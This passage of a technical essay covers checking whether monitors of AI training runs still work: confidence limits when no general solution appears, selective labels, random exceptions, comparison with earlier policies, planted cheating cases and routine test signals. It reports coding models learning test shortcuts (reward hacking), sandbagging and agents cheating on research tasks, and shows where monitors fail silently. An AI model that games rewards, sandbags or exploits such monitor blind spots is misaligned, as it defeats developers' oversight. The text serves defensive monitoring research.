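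The same calculation limits what a developer can conclude from seeing no G. If G had a probability above 0.3%, more than 95% of batches of 1,000 rollouts would contain at least one G. A batch with none therefore still allows a rate of up to about 0.3%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) addressed this rule to fellow surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications in their series of endoscopic operations. They recommend it for samples of more than 30. For a group of eight rollouts it gives 38%, while the exact limit is 31%, so a model that writes G almost a third of the time could still produce a group with none.

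A developer could turn the rule into an exploration floor, a minimum share for each behaviour that the monitor depends on. With a floor of 0.3%, 95% of batches of 1,000 would contain at least one general solution, but one example is too little evidence for most conclusions. The Hoeffding test in the section on fallbacks needed ten, and a 95% chance of getting at least ten in a batch requires a floor of about 1.6%.

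One way to reach the floor is to change the prompt for a small share of rollouts, for instance by asking for a function that works on any list. Jiang and colleagues did the reverse, using prompts that encouraged shortcuts. The training program should leave these extra rollouts out of its update, or it will reward the model for whatever they contain, including shortcuts.

The rule also assumes independent samples. If the 1,000 rollouts are 100 attempts at each of ten problems, they provide a lot of evidence about those ten problems but count as only ten observations of problems in general. Even if no attempt produces a G, the model could still be writing general solutions on up to 26% of other problems.

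### Refused cases and selective labels

If a developer discards every program that the monitor flags without running the held-out tests on it, the developer will never find out how many of those programs were general solutions. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) describes the same difficulty in bail decisions. Courts can record whether a defendant fails to appear only if a judge releases that defendant. The paper's method, contraction, relies on lenient judges releasing some people whom stricter judges would have detained, so that the records include outcomes for those people.

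This can't help with cases where all judges agree. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that positivity is rarely a reasonable assumption here, because people experts easily classify as too risky never enter the data.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the recorded outcome as

Y = Z × Y*

where Y* is the true outcome and Z is 1 if anyone observed it and 0 if not. An outcome that nobody observed therefore enters the data as zero, just as a missing behaviour does in the inverse-propensity estimator. An analyst who keeps Z can at least tell the two kinds of zero apart. To get a single estimate, the paper has to assume strict overlap and that, given the recorded information, missing outcomes resemble observed ones. If a judge acts on information that isn't in the records, it can offer only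 partial answers, such as bounds.

Random exceptions supply the missing outcomes directly. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk by Manapat published in 2018, explains how the payments company Stripe used them in its fraud filter. The filter gives each payment a risk score from 0 to 100 and, in Manapat's example, blocks everything above 50. He describes training a new model after a year of blocking, with the same features and algorithm, and getting much worse results. He thinks this happened mainly because the filter had changed the data available for training, not because fraudsters had changed their methods.

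Stripe's first remedy was to let through a random 5% of the payments that it would have blocked. Manapat illustrates the calculation with invented figures:

| Risk score | Payments | Payments with a known outcome | Known frauds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 |
| Above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 |

Each of the 5,000 exceptions stands for 20 high-scoring payments. The 4,000 frauds among them therefore represent about 80,000, so the filter identifies about 80,000 of an estimated 90,000 frauds, or 89%. The other 1,000 exceptions were legitimate, so about one in five refusals was a mistake. Getting these estimates meant letting the 4,000 frauds go through.

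This is importance weighting with probabilities the company chose itself. Stripe later made exceptions rarer as the risk score rose, so that it took most of its losses on payments where the model was least certain. But a payment that gets through with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a weight of 10,000, so Stripe's rolling 90-day estimates jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the period. Manapat also warns that a fraudster may try the same card ten times in a row. These attempts aren't independent, so he recommends randomising whole payment sessions.

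A coding monitor needs random checks on the programs it clears as well as those it flags. Stripe eventually learns about fraud in the payments it approves, because cardholders dispute them. A shortcut that passes the visible test may never draw a complaint, so somebody has to pick cleared programs at random and run the held-out tests. Coding also has an advantage over payments, because a developer can test a flagged program in isolation without delivering it to anyone.

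Random exceptions help when a filter removes cases after the policy has produced them, but they do little when training removes the behaviour from the policy itself. Exempting a random 5% of rollouts from a monitor penalty only reduces the average penalty by 5%, and if S still earns less than G, S will still become rare.

Exceptions are too dangerous when one of them could cause a death or an irreversible loss. Stripe could limit its losses, and Manapat imagines a risk team that allows $10,000 of deliberate fraud a month. But if a monitor flags an AI agent's attempts to delete a company's backups, letting 5% of them proceed could destroy the backups. Making exceptions rarer reduces the danger but also provides less information. At 1 in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 flagged attempts for a 95% chance of at least one exception. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems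 when humans make the decisions*, notes that high stakes make careful evaluation essential but also complicate it, since the available data come from the decision system that the new one is meant to improve. The developer could instead run the deletion on a copy of the backups, or have a person judge the flagged attempts without allowing any of them.

### Running an earlier policy from the same starting point

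An earlier copy of the coding model can supply a general solution when all eight of the current model's rollouts are shortcuts. If the developer adds this solution to the monitor's comparison group, and it scores 0.1 while the shortcuts score 0.9, each shortcut's standardised score rises from 0 to 0.35 and the log shows a penalty. Noise also matters much less. If one shortcut scores 0.01 more than the other seven, the difference is 0.04 standard deviations, compared with about 3 in a group without the general solution. But GRPO cancels a penalty that all eight rollouts share, so the policy won't change unless the general solution also joins the group that GRPO uses to compute advantages.

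In *The Unexpired Plan*, Zhao and Scherer (2026) tested this kind of comparison on simulated robots. A diffusion policy controls a robot by refining random noise, step by step, into a short sequence of movements. This takes a lot of computation, so developers add accelerators that skip steps or reuse earlier results. An accelerator often has its own monitor, which compares a stored intermediate result with a fresh one and allows reuse while they agree.

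Such a monitor can fail completely. One accelerator reduced success on a set of ten tasks from 97% to 6%, yet according to its log the monitor had approved all 161,000 reuses. The monitor recorded a value only when it approved, so its rejections were missing from the log, a problem known as selective labels. When Zhao and Scherer recorded every decision, the monitor approved only 53.8% of the time.

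They then ran 114 accelerator configurations on four families of policy, and paired every run with one by the original policy from an identical starting state. They measured

deviation = sum of |new action − original action| ÷ sum of |original action|

with a tiny constant added to the denominator. The median deviation was 0.018 for harmless configurations and 0.81 for those that lost at least ten percentage points of success. As a way of ranking configurations, deviation had an AUROC of 0.984, while one policy's own estimate of how well it was doing ranked failures no better than chance. The two groups still overlapped between 0.066 and 0.332. Zhao and Scherer's threshold of 0.15 would have passed two of the five collapses on PushT, a task in which the robot pushes a block into position.

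Running the original policy at every step would cancel the benefit of the accelerator. Zhao and Scherer avoid this by reusing plans the original has already made. If it plans ten movements and the robot carries out two before planning again, eight are left over. The monitor compares the accelerator's next four outputs with these, which takes almost no extra computation, before the original runs again. With this monitor, the configurations they selected needed 1.55 to 3.09 times less computation per step than the original policy. For the accelerator that had fallen to 6%, the monitor cut the loss from 91 percentage points to 0.3, but the speed-up shrank from 1.70 times to 1.05.

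Zhao and Scherer had all four families available when they designed the method, so they ran a more demanding test on a fifth after fixing every setting. On this family, which involved inserting a peg into a tight hole, the selected accelerator lost 8.7 points without the monitor and 0.2 with it.

Comparing against the leftover plan misses an accelerator that simply repeats an old plan, because its output matches the reference almost perfectly even though it does not account for anything that has happened since. Zhao and Scherer therefore needed a separate check for repetition. A coding monitor would have the same problem if its reference came from a model that had already learned the shortcut.

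The comparison also weakens when the new policy reaches situations that the old one never does. If a developer evaluates an accelerator on recordings of the original policy, every step begins from a situation that the original reached, so the accelerator's errors never build up. When Zhao and Scherer chose a PushT accelerator this way and ran it without a monitor, it lost 31.2 points. They chose another by letting each candidate act and checking what the original would have done in the same situations, and that one lost 9.4 points.

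The monitor can still get a number by consulting the old policy in new situations, but the old policy may act badly in situations it has never encountered. This hardly matters for `total`, where both models start from the same problem and write one program, but it does matter for an agent that works on a project for hours. Once the new model has rewritten the test files, the old model's next step is weak evidence of normal behaviour, because the old model might never have reached that state. Tan and colleagues' use of a second model has the same limitation.

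Accelerators are also an easy case because they are supposed to imitate the original, whereas training is supposed to change the model. If the old coding model wrote G half the time, a new one that writes only G has moved just as far from it as one that writes only S. A developer can use deviation to detect that something has changed, but needs another check, such as held-out tests, to see whether the change is for the better.

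### Planted test cases and how to score them

To find out whether a monitor can recognise S, a developer can provoke some shortcuts or write them by hand. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the full paper on OpenAI's 13 evaluations, score monitors with a measure called g-mean²:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is how often the monitor flags cases that have the behaviour, and the true negative rate is how often it clears cases that don't. Multiplying the two gives a score of 0 for a monitor that flags everything (1 × 0) and 0.25 for one that flips a coin (0.5 × 0.5).

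Guan and colleagues chose this measure because models misbehave at different rates. The more common F1 score combines the true positive rate with precision, the share of flags that are correct, and precision falls as the behaviour becomes rarer. For a monitor that is right 99% of the time on both kinds of case, the two measures compare as follows:

| Share of rollouts that are shortcuts | F1 | g-mean² |
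|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 1% | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| 0.1% | 0.17 | 0.98 |

The constant right-hand column is useful for comparing models, but it does not show when the evidence is running out. With no shortcuts at all, the true positive rate is zero divided by zero. Guan and colleagues therefore drop an evaluation when a model shows too little of the behaviour. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, a follow-up post by Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), gives the minimum for most evaluations as three cases with the behaviour. This is a low minimum, because a monitor that catches only 37% of shortcuts would still catch three out of three about 5% of the time.

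Researchers can use impossible tasks to collect examples of a model taking shortcuts it wasn't told to take. OpenAI takes coding problems and adds a requirement that no program can meet, such as an unachievable running time. If the tests pass anyway, the model must have cheated. This method identifies cheating without using the monitor, but it produces no examples of cheating once a model stops cheating on such tasks.

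Other evaluations change the prompt and test whether a monitor can tell that the change influenced the model. Suppose a model guesses among four answers and picks D 25% of the time. After a hint that the answer is D, it picks D 85% of the time. The hint raised the rate by 60 points, so it must account for at least 0.60 ÷ 0.85, or 71%, of the D answers, though nobody can tell which ones. Guan and colleagues give the monitor a full true-positive score if it flags at least 71% of the D answers, and a proportionally lower score if it flags fewer. For true negatives, they combine the monitor's performance with and without the hint, so the monitor can't score well just by recognising prompts that lack a hint.

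This kind of evaluation once kept producing scores after the behaviour it measured had largely disappeared. One of OpenAI's tests looks for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately answers badly. It includes a warning to the model that developers won't deploy it if it shows advanced knowledge of dangerous subjects. Late in one reinforcement learning run, the model largely stopped sandbagging, and the monitorability score for this test appeared to drop. Such a drop would normally suggest that the model was hiding its reasoning. But OpenAI's program kept every problem on which the warning seemed to have some effect, and when the true effect is zero, about half of all problems meet that condition by chance. As a result, the monitor was being marked down for failing to find sandbagging in ordinary mistakes.

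The corrected program uses 60% of the 30 samples it takes under each condition to test whether the effect on a problem is clearly above zero. It computes the score from the rest, so that a lucky sample can't affect both the test and the score. From about step 600, fewer than 10% of problems passed this test, and the program now marks the score as too unreliable to report.

OpenAI also tested its evaluations by damaging models on purpose. In one run, it rewarded a model for writing reasoning that made its actions hard to predict, and the overall score fell sharply. In another, it penalised the model for mentioning three specific topics, including reward hacking. Only one of the 13 evaluations showed a small decline, possibly because those topics were rare in the training data. A developer with only one or two planted tests could easily miss such a narrow change.

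### Whether planted cases resemble real ones

Planted cases are often the only practical option. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) wanted examples of AI agents cheating on machine learning research tasks, but agents told not to cheat rarely did, and then only in a few ways. The researchers therefore had a language model insert cheating commands into honest transcripts and edit the later outputs to match. Two other models audited each result, and people settled the disagreements. Their benchmark, HackBench, has 128 transcripts with planted cheating and 41 with natural cheating.

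In HackBench, the monitor's task is to identify the exact commands that cheat. A typical transcript has 264 commands, of which one is a cheat. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, reached an average F1 of 65 out of 100. That score covers planted and natural cheating together, so it doesn't show whether one is easier to find. All 169 transcripts contain cheating, so HackBench can't measure how often a monitor raises a false alarm on an honest one.

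Planted shortcuts may differ from those a policy learns in training. According to *Countdown-Code* (2026), earlier demonstrations of reward hacking typically relied on prompting a model to cheat or training it on examples of cheating. A model that cheats on request may discuss the request in its chain of thought, and a monitor may come to depend on that discussion.

Training a detector on some examples of misbehaviour can make it worse at detecting others. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined data on reward hacking from eleven public sources, some with provoked cheating and some with unprompted cheating. They trained a small model as a detector on five sources at a time and tested it on a sixth. Training raised its average AUROC from 0.859 to 0.895 and improved its score on five of the six sources, but lowered it from 0.869 to 0.729 on the other. The drop was larger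 when the format changed. A detector trained on multiple-choice examples scored 0.999 on that format but 0.492 on free-form answers, where the untrained model had scored 0.783. In *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), training on known kinds of misbehaviour greatly improved detection of those kinds but helped little with others, or even made detection worse.

The accuracy of detectors without special training also varies by source. Of the detectors that Quan and colleagues compared on all sources, the four strongest were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on two collections of long, multi-step agent transcripts than on the rest. The collections differ in length, format and type of cheating as well as in how researchers obtained them, so these results can't isolate the effect of prompting. But they show that a high score on one set of planted cases doesn't reliably predict performance on another.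 A developer who plants only `return 6` hasn't tested whether the monitor catches other kinds of cheating.

### Routine checks

Three inexpensive checks cover different faults in the coding monitor.

| Check | What the developer does | Fault it can reveal | Fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | Counts confirmed S and G in the last 1,000 rollouts, problem by problem | Nothing to compare | A disconnected monitor |
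| Test signal | Sends known programs through the live monitor every ten training steps | A stopped or misread monitor, or a hidden default | New kinds of shortcut |
| Out-of-band check | Runs held-out tests on 300 random rollouts | Shortcuts that the monitor clears | Shortcuts that also pass the held-out tests |

The counts have to come from held-out tests or human labels, because a failed monitor can't count its own reference samples. They should appear beside the score, and "no comparison" should replace the score when either count is too low. The mean importance weight can summarise them, and an alert like Prometheus's `absent()` can report when a count disappears. A count from before training isn't enough, since one of Zhou and Tao's runs had switched to shortcuts by step 28.

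Test signals need to follow the same path as real rollouts. Zhou and Tao's probe passed its offline trial, but a single known shortcut sent through the training software would have received a score of about a billionth. The test signals should include a group made up entirely of known shortcuts. If the monitor returns zero for that group, the developer can discover this default before a policy exploits it.

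The interval between tests sets the longest time a fault can go unnoticed. A test alarm every half hour would have exposed FirstEnergy's stalled software at least about 20 minutes before the first critical line failed. Even a working monitor will sometimes miss a test case. One that catches 70% of shortcuts will miss a single test case 30% of the time, but it will miss five in a row only 0.24% of the time, so five straight misses are a good reason to stop the run. The developer also has to renew the test cases as the policy changes, or they will go out of date, as the examples behind Jiang and colleagues' word-frequency classifier did.

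Out-of-band checks catch problems the developer didn't think to plant. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) lists several used for reward hacking, including reading transcripts by hand and comparing the reward a model was trained on with a truer measure of success. It notes that Anthropic has evaluated Claude with held-out tests, impossible problems and classifiers. If 300 random rollouts all pass the held-out tests, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% on the rate of detectable shortcuts. The sample has to be random, because one drawn only from flagged programs would leave out everything the monitor misses.

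Held-out tests stay independent only while training has no access to them. If their results become part of the reward, or if the developer repeatedly picks the saved model that does best on them, the policy can come to fit those tests too, and the developer will need new ones.
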